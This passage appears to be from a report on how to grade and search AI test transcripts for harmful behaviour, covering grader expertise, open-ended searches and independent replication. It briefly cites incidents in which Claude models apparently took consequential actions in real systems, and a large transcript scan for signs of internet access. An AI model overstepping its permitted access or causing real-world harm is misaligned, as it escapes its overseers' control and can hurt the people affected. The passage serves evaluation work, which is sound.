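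Severity also depends on facts outside the transcript. Instructions may be dangerous or useless depending on whether they would work, and Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can judge code but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Graders therefore need relevant expertise, as well as information about who could have acted on the output and what happened as a result. In the Claude incidents, the consequences were far more serious because the systems were real. This did not change the information the models had when they decided, so the procedure has graders judge the reasoning first.

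The open-ended search needs its own time and staff because graders given a definition will mostly find what it describes. An easy way to start is to ask testers whether they noticed harmful results outside the assigned scenario, as NIST did. Even a very large search can be narrow. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after the incidents, but the first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed unrelated failures. The company's pre-release testing had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

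Readers who search freely will also find some patterns that are only coincidences. As with auditors' written predictions, someone else should test each finding in new conversations, with graders who have not heard about it.
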